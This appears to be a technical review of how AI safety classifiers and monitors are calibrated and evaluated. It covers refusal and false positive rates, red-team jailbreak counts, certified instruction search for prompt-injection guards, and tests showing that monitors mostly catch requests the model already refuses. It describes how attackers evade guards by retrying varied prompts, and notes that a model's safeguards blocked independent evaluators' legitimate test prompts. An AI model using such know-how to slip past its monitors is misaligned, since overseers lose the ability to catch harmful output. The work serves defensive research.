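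OpenAI's biology monitor also has two tiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that decides whether content concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute to examine the content that does. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising bad intent, so the first tier should miss little. But it also escalates harmless biology content, such as students' homework, which the second tier then has to process. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model also refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. If harmful requests are more common among those users, a lower cutoff makes sense for them. The card's jailbreak tests leave out the production safeguards, so they measure the model's own refusals and not the monitor's H.

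### What each refusal rate measures

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The "two classifiers" are their own version of the 2025 design.

| System | Model protected | Relative computing cost | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
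| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

They contrast the 0.050% with the 0.38% of 2025, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.050% is the share of queries that the classifiers flagged, while the 0.38% is an increase over Claude's own refusals, measured on conversations, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. A rate per conversation tends to be higher than a rate per query, because a conversation can contain many queries, any of which may be flagged.

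The 0.073% rate is a better baseline, and the final system's refusal rate is about a third lower. But it is higher than the rates of the two systems in between, so the probe's main contribution was to cut costs. Even these comparisons are rough, because the systems protected different models, whose users may have sent different requests. All four rates are below 0.1%, presumably because Claude's users send a different mix of requests from WildChat's.

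### The refusal rate as a stand-in for the false positive rate

Nobody labelled the production traffic, so none of these figures is strictly a false positive rate. Let r be the share of all traffic that a guard refuses and π the base rate of harmful inputs. Then

r = πH + (1 − π)(1 − B)

Subtracting the false positive rate, 1 − B, from both sides gives

r − (1 − B) = π · (H − (1 − B))

If a guard flags harmful inputs more often than benign ones, the right-hand side is positive and at most π, so the refusal rate overstates the false positive rate by at most the base rate.

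For a guard with r = 0.05% and H = 95%, the false positive rate would be as follows.

| Harmful share of traffic | False positive rate | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0499% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.049% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.041% | 19% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 0.012% | 76% |

The stand-in is accurate only if harmful inputs are rare compared with refusals. The base rate in many of the earlier examples, one harmful input in a thousand, would be far too high. At that rate, a guard with H = 95% would refuse 0.095% of traffic even if it never blocked a benign request. The final system refuses only 0.050%, so either CBRN requests are much rarer than one in a thousand or the guard misses at least half of them. The first explanation seems much more likely because the subject is so narrow.

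If a developer kept the refusal rate constant by resetting the threshold on live traffic, a surge in attacks would use up the refusal budget, the threshold would rise, and more harmful requests would get through. A threshold calibrated on a fixed collection such as WildChat doesn't change when attackers become more active.

### Vulnerabilities found per thousand queries

For harmful inputs, Cunningham and colleagues count high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They divide this count by the number of queries that red-teamers sent.

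| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two language models | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

These rates can't be converted into H, because they count methods of attack rather than harmful inputs. If someone sent 20,000 queries before finding a method that worked, that would count as one vulnerability in 20,000 queries, even if the guard then missed nearly every prompt that used the method. The rates also depend on the attackers' skill, pay and information. For the two cascades, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria.

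The counts are also very small. One discovery in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the measured rate for the 2025 design. Pooling the three newer systems, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, gives stronger evidence. Their combined rate is less than half the old rate, and if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in twenty. Even this calculation treats queries as independent, although one person's attempts usually resemble each other.

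Universal jailbreaks, which work on all eight questions, became rarer too. Participants found four for the two classifiers, one for the exchange classifier and none for either cascade. However, experts outside the reward programme found some for the cascade of two language models, using automated tools and substantial effort.

A 2025 test by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to measuring H. It used jailbreak attempts with techniques absent from the training data. Claude alone blocked 14% of them, and adding the classifiers raised that to over 95%. If Claude's own refusals stayed the same, the classifiers stopped at least 81 of every 86 attempts that Claude alone would have let through, or about 94%. The attempts were fixed in advance, though, so they didn't adapt to the guard as a red-teamer's would.

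### Sending a flagged request to a weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic changed what happens after a classifier flags a request. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a highly capable model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the large-scale copying of a model's abilities. When one of these classifiers flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

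Rerouting a benign prompt annoys the user less than refusing it, which justifies a lower threshold. If rerouting is only a tenth as annoying, a miss that counted as much as 200 false refusals now counts as much as 2,000 false reroutes. In the example with four kinds of prompt, that is enough for the guard to flag the medical, legal and security questions as well. This assumes that the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help, so that rerouting an attack is as good as refusing it.

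Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the company deliberately has its classifiers block. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and at launch the classifiers blocked almost all biology queries.

The published figures for Fable 5 are not false positive rates:

- At launch, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. This includes correct flags, and one session can contain many requests.
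- A classifier added in June, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags benign requests more often during routine coding, but Anthropic doesn't state how much more often.
- An update in August reduced the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

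Anthropic achieved the 85% reduction by rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generating new training data and retraining the classifier, not simply by raising a threshold. It checked that the new version still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but gave no rejection rate for either version, so we can't tell whether H changed.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* also covers the newer Fable 5.2. It lists biology, distillation and frontier language model development as the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, again without numbers. It tells users to expect frequent rerouting in cybersecurity. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model.

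Rerouting a request still disadvantages the user. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic could instead have held Fable 5 back until its biology classifier was more precise, but estimated that this would have delayed general release by weeks or months.

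## A guard that returns only block or allow: choosing its instructions under a certified miss rate

Google DeepMind and Anthropic could set thresholds because they could read their classifiers' scores. Many developers instead use a general-purpose language model hosted by another company. They write instructions (a system prompt) describing what to block, and the model answers "block" or "allow". If the model returns no score, the developer has to tune the guard by rewriting the instructions.

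Such guards differ widely in how much harmful content they miss and how much benign content they flag. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, Llama-3.1-8B missed 8% of harmful content and flagged 85% of benign content, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% and flagged 10%.

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the instructions with the highest B among those with a miss rate of at most α, a limit the developer picks. Because the limit has to hold for future attacks as well as those in the test data, the method uses a statistical procedure that has at most a 10% chance of approving any instructions whose true miss rate exceeds α.

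A guard's score comes from token probabilities, which some hosted models return. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 can return them if its reasoning effort is "none", the default. Setting a temperature also requires "none", and Jawad and colleagues ran gpt-5.4-mini at temperature 0, so it could probably have returned scores too. In Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the setting that requests token probabilities is listed as ignored.

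### Why instructions are harder to tune than a threshold

A developer can raise a threshold step by step until the miss rate reaches α, but instructions have no such order. Adding a sentence may improve one rate and worsen the other, improve both or worsen both, and nobody can list every possible text. Each new version also requires running the model on all the test prompts again, while a new threshold reuses the old scores.

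The lack of order also complicates the statistics. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) starts by assuming that each possible setting of a model has an error rate above α, and approves a setting only if the data reject this assumption. Testing many settings gives bad ones more chances to pass by luck. If 20 bad settings each had a 10% chance of passing and the tests were independent, at least one would pass 88% of the time.

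The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 10% by the number of settings, so each of the 20 settings may wrongly pass with probability at most 0.5%. The chance that any of them wrongly passes is then at most 10%, whether or not the tests are independent. The developer can choose any setting that passes, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

Thresholds don't need this correction. A developer can start with the strictest one, test progressively looser ones at the full 10% level, and stop at the first failure. The developer can approve a bad threshold only after approving the first bad one in the sequence, and the test of that one wrongly approves it at most 10% of the time. The method is valid for any order fixed without looking at the test data, but it works well only if the good settings come early. A developer could order instructions by their miss rate on training data,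 but Jawad and colleagues use Bonferroni.

### How many attacks a certificate needs

Suppose a guard misses k of m attacks. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, is the miss rate q at which k or fewer misses would have probability β:

sum over j from 0 to k of C(m, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(m − j) = β

Any miss rate above q would make such a good result even less likely. Here β is the permitted chance of error, which is 0.10 for a single candidate and 0.005 for each of 20. If the guard misses nothing, the equation reduces to (1 − q)^m = β, and bringing q down to α takes

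m ≥ ln β / ln(1 − α)

| Goal | Candidates | Confidence | Examples needed with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 1 | 90% | 22 harmful |
| Miss rate below 10% | 20 | 90% | 51 harmful |
| Miss rate below 1% | 1 | 90% | 230 harmful |
| Miss rate below 1% | 20 | 90% | 528 harmful |
| False positive rate below 0.1% | 1 | 95% | 2,995 benign |

Going from one candidate to 20 only slightly more than doubles the requirement, because the requirement grows logarithmically with the number of candidates. Making the limit ten times stricter multiplies the requirement by about ten.

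Real guards make some errors, so they need more examples. Deepset, one of the datasets Jawad and colleagues use, has 149 attacks for certification. To be certified at a miss rate below 10%, instructions tested as one of 20 candidates may miss at most 5 of these attacks (3.4%), while instructions tested alone could miss 9. Instructions with a true miss rate of 5% would pass 79% of the time if tested alone but only 24% as one of 20. Another dataset, BIPIA, has 903 attacks for certification. There, instructions tested as one of 20 may miss about 67 (7.4%), and those with a true miss rate of 5% would almost always pass.

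Without this safety margin, a policy can exceed its limit on new data. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), filtering policies chosen to refuse at most 10% of benign prompts in the training data refused 14.0% of held-out benign prompts.

### CPS: write the candidates first, then test them

Jawad and colleagues propose two procedures. Both use 20% of the data to write instructions, 60% to certify them and 20% for a final test. The simpler procedure, CPS (certified prompt search), has four steps:

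1. Draw 20 random samples from the training data and use each to write one candidate set of instructions.
2. Run every candidate on the certification attacks and compute its Clopper-Pearson bound with β = 0.005.
3. Keep the candidates whose bound is at most α.
4. Choose the one with the highest B on the benign certification examples.

If no candidate survives the third step, CPS returns nothing.

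The candidate instructions come from GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a program designed to improve instructions without gradients. It runs the current instructions on a few examples, then prompts a language model with the outputs and feedback to write a better version. The new version joins the pool if its average score on those examples is higher. To avoid getting stuck, GEPA picks the next version to rewrite from those that scored best so far on at least one example, even if their average is lower. On six tasks, it beat GRPO by 6% on average and needed up to 35 times fewer sampled answers. But GEPA maximises an average score without limiting misses, so CPS has to impose the limit afterwards.

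CPS also guarantees something about B. With N candidates, b benign examples and a further chance of error δ, the chosen instructions' true B is within

√(2 ln(2N/δ) / b)

of the best among the certified candidates. For δ = 10% this is 12 percentage points on BIPIA and 22 on Deepset, so the guarantee is loose.

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) had already certified instructions from a fixed list. In one example, a company tests all 25 combinations of five system prompts and five sample exchanges. The framework can also bound quantities other than an average, such as the loss among the worst-affected users.

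### CRISP: let the test results guide the rewriting

CPS can't help if all 20 candidates are poor. The second procedure, CRISP, starts from simple instructions and makes up to two rewrites in each of 20 rounds. For one rewrite, it takes the certified instructions with the highest B on the training data and asks a language model to correct as many as three false blocks. For the other, it takes the uncertified instructions with the lowest training miss rate and asks for a version that catches as many as three missed attacks. Both requests include examples that the current instructions handle correctly and the new version should still get right.

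Each rewrite therefore depends on earlier test results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that reusing a test set this way easily leads to overfitting. CRISP can test up to 41 candidates, and a Bonferroni correction for 41 would not be enough, because it assumes the candidates were fixed before anyone saw the data. Using fresh attacks for every test would be valid, but BIPIA's 903 attacks would provide only 22 for each of 41 candidates, and each candidate would need at least 58 without a miss.

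Limiting the information that each test returns to the search solves this problem. Suppose each test returned only "pass" or "fail". Once the training data and the rewriting model's random choices are fixed, so is the first candidate. The second can be one of two texts, depending on the first result, and the third one of four, so a chain of 20 tests could involve at most 1,048,575 texts. These possible texts are fixed before anyone looks at the certification data, which only affect which of them are tested. A Bonferroni correction for all of these texts needs 154 attacks without a miss, about three times as many as for 20 candidates. If each test instead returned the exact number of misses among 903 attacks, the correction would need about 1,250.

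CRISP does this more economically with Guess-and-Check, a method from Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*. Each candidate goes through up to three stages:

1. **Guess.** Compute the upper bound from the training attacks. If it is above α, reject the candidate without looking at the certification attacks.
2. **Check.** Otherwise, compute the bound from the certification attacks. If it is lower than the training bound, report the training bound. The search learns only that the check passed.
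3. **Round.** If the check fails, report the certification miss rate, rounded down to a coarse grid, plus a margin that more than makes up for the rounding.

A failed check reveals more than a passed one, so it makes later tests stricter. If the margin is too small to allow any rounding, the search stops. After i checks and f failures, the permitted error for the next test is

β = 0.10 · c_i · c_f / ν, with c_j = 6 / (3.1416² · (j + 1)²)

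where ν is an upper limit on the number of paths with that many checks and failures. The weights c_j sum to 1, so the total chance of error stays at or below 10% however long the search runs. CRISP doesn't use the benign certification examples until the final choice, so they remain fresh.

The drawback is that later candidates face stricter tests. Even with no failed checks, β falls from 3.7% at the first check to 0.04% at the tenth. The guess stage can be the main obstacle because the training set is small. Deepset has 58 training attacks, and at α = 0.10 the formula allows the first candidate to miss one of them and the next three to miss none. From the fifth check on, even catching all 58 gives a bound above 10%, so at most four candidates can reach the certification data. BIPIA has 301 training attacks, of which a candidate may miss 20 (6.6%) at the first check but only 12 (4.0%) at the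 twentieth.

### What the two procedures achieved

Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures on prompt injection, where an attacker uses text to try to override a model's instructions. The attacks in BIPIA are hidden in outside content that the model reads, while those in Deepset are typed directly by users. The table shows results on the final test data.

| Guard model and data | α | CPS miss rate | CPS B | CRISP miss rate | CRISP B |
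|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, BIPIA | 0.10 | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| | 0.20 | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| | 0.30 | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |
| gpt-4o-mini, Deepset | 0.10 | none certified | – | 2% | 83% |
| | 0.20 | 5% | 97% | 13% | 95% |
| | 0.30 | 16% | 96% | 11% | 96% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, BIPIA | 0.10 | none certified | – | 1% | 78% |
| | 0.20 | none certified | – | 14% | 85% |
| | 0.30 | 17% | 86% | 18% | 89% |
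| gpt-5.4-mini, Deepset | 0.10 | none certified | – | 4% | 94% |
| | 0.20 | 9% | 99% | 5% | 99% |
| | 0.30 | 15% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

The miss rates of all the certified instructions stayed within α. CPS certified nothing in four of the twelve settings, while CRISP certified an instruction in all twelve. For gpt-5.4-mini on BIPIA at α = 0.20, CPS failed because it lacked good candidates rather than data. A candidate could have missed about 149 of the 903 attacks (16.5%) and still passed, so all 20 candidates must have missed more. On Deepset at α = 0.10, the small certification set probably contributed to the failure.

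With gpt-4o-mini on BIPIA, CRISP's B rose from 58% at α = 0.10 to 86% at 0.20 and stayed there at 0.30. Jawad and colleagues take such increases as evidence that α is a usable control. But CPS already passed 84% of benign inputs at 0.10, so CRISP's 58% reflects its stricter tests or an unlucky search rather than the 10% limit itself. In the eight settings where both procedures succeeded, CPS had the higher B in three, CRISP in one, and they tied in four. A developer could run CPS first and CRISP only if CPS finds nothing, allowing each a 5% chance of error.

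CRISP's early rewrites tend to be overcautious. In a separate run with gpt-5.4-mini on BIPIA at α = 0.20, the starting instructions failed. The first rewrite passed, with a miss rate of 1% but a B of only 50%. After ten rounds the miss rate was 11% and B was 83%, and another 30 rounds brought no improvement.

The next table compares the gpt-4o-mini guards on BIPIA with instructions that other optimisers wrote for the same model, and with classifiers trained to detect injections.

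| Guard | Miss rate | B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting instructions | 60% | 90% |
| ProTeGi (optimised instructions) | 19% | 80% |
| GEPA (optimised instructions) | 33% | 90% |
| MIPROv2 (optimised instructions) | 37% | 88% |
| PIGuard (trained classifier) | 15% | 86% |
| Prompt Guard (trained classifier) | 13% | 78% |
| ProtectAI (trained classifier) | 88% | 88% |
| CPS, α = 0.20 | 12% | 86% |
| CRISP, α = 0.20 | 11% | 86% |

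ProTeGi's measured miss rate of 19% doesn't show that it meets a 20% limit, because with 294 test attacks the true rate could easily be 22%. CRISP's advantage over PIGuard is about 12 attacks, which could be chance. For ProtectAI, H + B is 1.00, which is no better than blocking at random. The comparison uses the trained classifiers' own block-or-allow labels, but these classifiers compute scores internally, so a developer who runs one could move its threshold and certify the result.

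Repeated experiments suggest that the procedure is conservative. Jawad and colleagues drew 50 new splits of BIPIA and ran CRISP on each. It certified instructions on 49 splits at α = 0.20 and on all 50 at α = 0.30. The test miss rate never exceeded the limit, although the guarantee allows failures in up to 10% of runs. The miss rate averaged 9% at α = 0.20 and 15% at α = 0.30, about half of each limit, and the unused allowance probably lowered B somewhat. The splits overlap because they all come from one pool of examples.

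None of these guards would suit a service where attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand were an attack, only 0.6% of the inputs blocked by a guard with H = 89% and B = 86% would be attacks. The certificate doesn't limit false positives. Showing that their rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 benign examples with none blocked, and BIPIA's certification set has 897.

### A search without a certificate

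Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, also searches over instructions, but minimises a weighted score and gives no guarantee. The system is Mistral-7B-Instruct with four optional safety instructions and a filter on its answers that has three modes, which makes 48 configurations. The score to minimise is

0.4 · (malware success rate) + 0.4 · (jailbreak success rate) + 0.1 · (benign prompts with answers flagged as harmful) + 0.1 · (delay)

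with each term normalised. A full search ran every configuration on 50 prompts of each kind, or 7,200 runs in all. Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to decide what to try next, ran 24 trials on ten prompts of each kind and then retested the best five on all 50. It found configurations about as good with 1,470 runs.

The measurements are too noisy to rank similar configurations. The filter's "strict" mode replaces answers that score at least 0.8 for harm, and its "mild" mode replaces those that score at least 0.5, so "strict" blocks fewer answers and should let more malware requests succeed. Yet with no safety instructions, malware requests succeeded 38% of the time under "strict" and 44% under "mild", a difference of three prompts.

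The same classifier also filters the answers and grades them. Under the "mild" filter, 90% of jailbreaks still counted as successes, even though a refusal had replaced every answer the filter rated as probably harmful. This is probably because the classifier processes the prompt along with the answer and flags even a refusal when the prompt looks dangerous. The benign term doesn't measure B, since refusing every benign prompt could lower it.

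In a Bonferroni test of 48 configurations, a configuration would have to catch 59 jailbreaks without a miss to certify a miss rate below 10%, so even a perfect one could not have passed with 50 prompts.

### When traffic changes or attackers adapt

The certificate assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the certification attacks. New kinds of attack, different users, or an update to the hosted model, which the developer doesn't control, can invalidate the certificate. Zollo and colleagues extend some of their bounds to cases where deployment data differ from validation data, but CPS and CRISP have no such extension.

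Attackers also retry. Jawad and colleagues took 30 BIPIA attacks, made many variants of each with changes such as odd capitals, misspellings and harmless padding, and counted an attack as successful if the guard allowed any variant. With MIPROv2's instructions, 80% of the attacks succeeded within 40 attempts, and with GEPA's, 80% succeeded within 100. With CRISP's instructions at α = 0.10, at most 7% succeeded within 100 attempts. If attempts were independent, a guard that missed only 2% of them would let 87% of attacks succeed within 100 attempts, so the CRISP guard must usually give the same verdict on variants of the same attack.

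That guard also blocks 42% of benign inputs, while the instructions from GEPA and MIPROv2 block 10–12%, so its resistance may come largely from blocking more inputs overall. The sample is also small, so two successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. The certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts.

A worst-case guarantee would cover every input of a given kind instead of an average over attacks. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) attempts to provide one by defining harmful regions among a classifier's internal activations and checking mathematically whether the classifier would pass any point inside them. Every classifier it tested had such points, though some may not correspond to any real text. The method requires access to the classifier's internals, so it can't certify a hosted model that returns only a verdict.

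## Seven monitors set to the same false positive rate

The guards in the earlier cases are hard to rank because each has its own operating point and test set. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compares how many harmful requests seven monitors catch when all are set to the same false positive rate.

Four of the monitors are guard models that read only the prompt: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before giving its verdict. The other three read the activations of the protected model, Google's Gemma 4 31B. Two are probes, one linear and one with attention. The third, Latent Guard, checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average activations for 100 harmful prompts or for 100 harmless ones.

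### One rule for every monitor

Karne ran each monitor on 10,000 opening prompts from WildChat, leaving out conversations flagged as toxic, and set its threshold at the score that 1% of the prompts exceeded. This makes the monitors comparable, as a shared refusal budget did for Anthropic's classifiers. With 10,000 prompts, each monitor's true false positive rate could still be between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

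The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it works equally well for probabilities, logits and similarity measures. A score of 0.9 doesn't have to mean a 90% chance of harm.

Setting monitors to the same false positive rate works less well when scores bunch together. The scores of gpt-oss-safeguard were so close to 1 that its threshold was within 0.00000001 of 1, and some verdicts depended on numerical noise. Between runs, 17–25% of its verdicts on the harmful requests changed, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

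The 647 harmful requests come from three public benchmarks. Karne tested each request in three versions that had the same intent but were more or less explicit, and sampled eight responses from Gemma to each version. A version counts as answered if at least one of the eight responses complied. Gemma answered 340 of the least explicit versions, 71 of the middle ones and 12 of the most explicit. All seven monitors also flagged less explicit requests less often.

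The monitors' ranking depends on the test set's wording, because H falls more sharply for some monitors than for others as the wording becomes less explicit. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the most explicit versions and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 76%, but on the least explicit versions they flagged 15% and 59%, respectively.

### Catching what the model would refuse anyway

A benchmark's H counts every harmful request equally, but blocking a request the model would have refused anyway changes little. Karne therefore measured H separately on requests the model refused and requests it answered. The table shows the results for the least explicit versions.

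| Monitor | AUROC | H, all 647 | H, 307 refused | H, 340 answered | Ratio, refused to answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 59% | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 54% | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 40% | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 44% | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 45% | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 43% | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
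| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 15% | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |

Every monitor caught requests that Gemma refused more often than requests it answered, though for gpt-oss-safeguard the difference could be close to zero. The attention probe beat Qwen3Guard on AUROC and overall H but caught fewer of the requests that Gemma answered.

If a is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, then

H = a · (H on answered requests) + (1 − a) · (H on refused requests)

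When a is small, the benchmark mostly measures the second term. In the middle versions, a is 11%. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 500 of the 647 requests, for an H of 77%, but Gemma answered only about 25 of those 500. Llama Guard 3 therefore stopped 35% of the 71 requests that Gemma answered, while a perfect guard would have stopped all of them.

Karne's data give limited support to the objection that the answered requests are simply milder, so the model and the monitors are right to let more of them pass. Gemma refused some requests in their most explicit version but answered them in a less explicit one. For 86% of these requests, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Human annotators judged nearly all the answers they checked to be harmful. When Karne pooled the four text guards, the ratio was also above 1 in each of eight categories of harm, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88.

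A request counted as "refused" can still be answered on another try, however. A model that complies 5% of the time has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of refusing all eight samples. Some catches on refused requests would therefore stop a user who keeps trying. The pattern also depends on the protected model. With Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the least explicit versions, the ratios for the four text guards ranged from 1.0 to 3.4.

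### A looser threshold and a different benign pool

Karne repeated the comparison with thresholds that flag up to 10% of WildChat. At 10%, the ratio of refused to answered was still above 1 for every monitor, ranging from 1.1 for WildGuard to 3.1 for Llama Guard 3. Part of the drop toward 1 is automatic, since a monitor that flags everything has a ratio of 1.

Karne built a second benign pool from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. At the thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of this pool. The only screen for harm in either pool was a toxicity flag, so some of the extra prompts the monitors flagged may be harmful. To flag only 1% of the LMSYS prompts, the monitors needed thresholds that would flag 0.2–0.5% of WildChat.

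The next table counts misses among the 344 requests that Gemma refused in their most explicit version but answered in a less explicit one.

| Monitor | Missed at 1% of WildChat | Missed at 1% of LMSYS | Missed at 10% of WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 | 270 | 108 (at 7.2%) |
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 | 39 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 330 | 85 |
| Attention probe | 259 | 328 | 93 |
| Latent Guard | 261 | 283 | 170 |
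| Linear probe | 270 | 326 | 107 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 | 272 |

A looser threshold catches many more of these requests, though the gap remains. WildGuard's misses fell from 177 to 39, but that threshold blocks one ordinary prompt in ten, which is too many for most chatbots. The ranking also depends on which collection of benign prompts is used to match the false positive rates. Qwen3Guard came third when Karne matched the monitors on WildChat, but tied for last on LMSYS.

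Combining monitors hardly helped. If a system blocks every prompt that either of two monitors flags, it makes the false positives of both, so both need stricter thresholds to keep the combined false positive rate within 1%. With those thresholds, the best pair missed 163 of the 344 requests, no fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of 21 pairs.

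Thresholds can transfer far worse than they did between Karne's two pools, which both consist of real chatbot prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to real users' prompts from ToxicChat. For MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with stored examples, the false positive rate on ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the protected model. Chance error from calibrating on only 200 prompts can't explain this, because it would put the true rate between about 2% and 9%.

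Resetting the threshold on benign prompts from the new population corrects the false positive rate. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), thresholds set to flag 5% of benign prompts from another dataset flagged 27–31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Thresholds set on half of the safe XSTest prompts flagged about 5% of the other half. This works however well the score separates safe prompts from unsafe ones, as long as the two halves are random samples of the same population. But it doesn't guarantee a useful H, because the methods caught between 6% and 86% of unsafe prompts at the corrected thresholds.

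Keeping false positives low can reduce H to almost zero. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ProtectAI's injection detector on attacks hidden in documents. Ordinary documents of the same kind scored so high that holding false positives at 1% required setting the threshold at the maximum score, and the detector then missed 98–99% of the attacks.

### Training at a fixed false positive rate

Karne also tried to improve Qwen3Guard by fine-tuning it on 450 of the 647 requests. After each training run, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of WildChat, so a higher H could not come just from blocking more ordinary prompts.

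The table shows H on the 105 held-out requests that Gemma answers in their least explicit version, then the average H on 24 benchmarks not used in training. The last three columns are false positive rates on ordinary held-out WildChat prompts, less explicit versions of harmless prompts, and XSTest's safe prompts.

| Training data | H, answered | H, unseen benchmarks | Ordinary | Less explicit | XSTest |
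|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 44% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Original harmful requests, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 46% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Three versions of each harmful request, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 64% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Three versions of both harmful and harmless prompts | 89% | 55% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 44% | 0.7–1.3% | 1.6–2.1% | 8.3% |
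| Three versions of both, plus harmless prompts with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 52% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Training on all three versions of the harmful requests raised H on answered requests from 24% to 98%. But the guard had seen many less explicit prompts labelled "unsafe" and few, if any, labelled "safe", and it then flagged 16.1% of the less explicit versions of harmless prompts. The 1% budget did not prevent this, presumably because such phrasing is uncommon in WildChat. Adding harmless prompts at the same three levels cut these false positives to 1.1% and left H at 89%. DARWIN-Guard's reworded benign prompts served the same purpose.

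All the fine-tuned guards blocked more of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words in harmless contexts. Fine-tuning on harmful text seems to have caused this by itself, since the guard trained only on the original requests blocked the most, at 13.7%.

To reduce false positives, Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that look dangerous. This lowered false positives on XSTest by only about one percentage point, and H on the unseen benchmarks fell from 55% back to its starting value of 44%. Karne's explanation is that OR-Bench prompts, all labelled "safe", touch on dangerous subjects in an indirect style similar to that of many attacks in the unseen benchmarks, so the guard learned to treat the style as a sign of safety. On the benchmarks that rely on persuasion, H dropped from 36% to 4%. The OR-Bench prompts did even more damage without the less explicit harmful requests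 to counterbalance them, and H on answered requests fell to 4%.

Longer training can't explain the loss, because the guard in the last row was trained for as many steps and kept most of its gain. Training on OR-Bench doesn't always hurt performance either, since DARWIN-Guard was trained on it and still improved on nine harmful benchmarks.

Training for the last row adds harmless prompts that contain alarming words, again at three levels of explicitness, and a loss penalty for moving a harmless prompt's score away from the original guard's. The false positive rate on XSTest halved to 4.8%, and H on answered requests changed little.

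The size of the improvement depends on which benign prompts are used to match the guards. Karne matched them on WildChat. The published threshold sweeps also allow a rough match on XSTest:

| Guard | WildChat flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged | H, answered | H, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, looser threshold | 5% | 8.0% | 62% | 62% |
| Three versions of both | 1% | 9.4% | 89% | 55% |
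| Untrained, slightly looser threshold | 2% | 1.6% | 45% | 53% |
| With alarming words and penalty | 1% | 4.8% | 88% | 52% |

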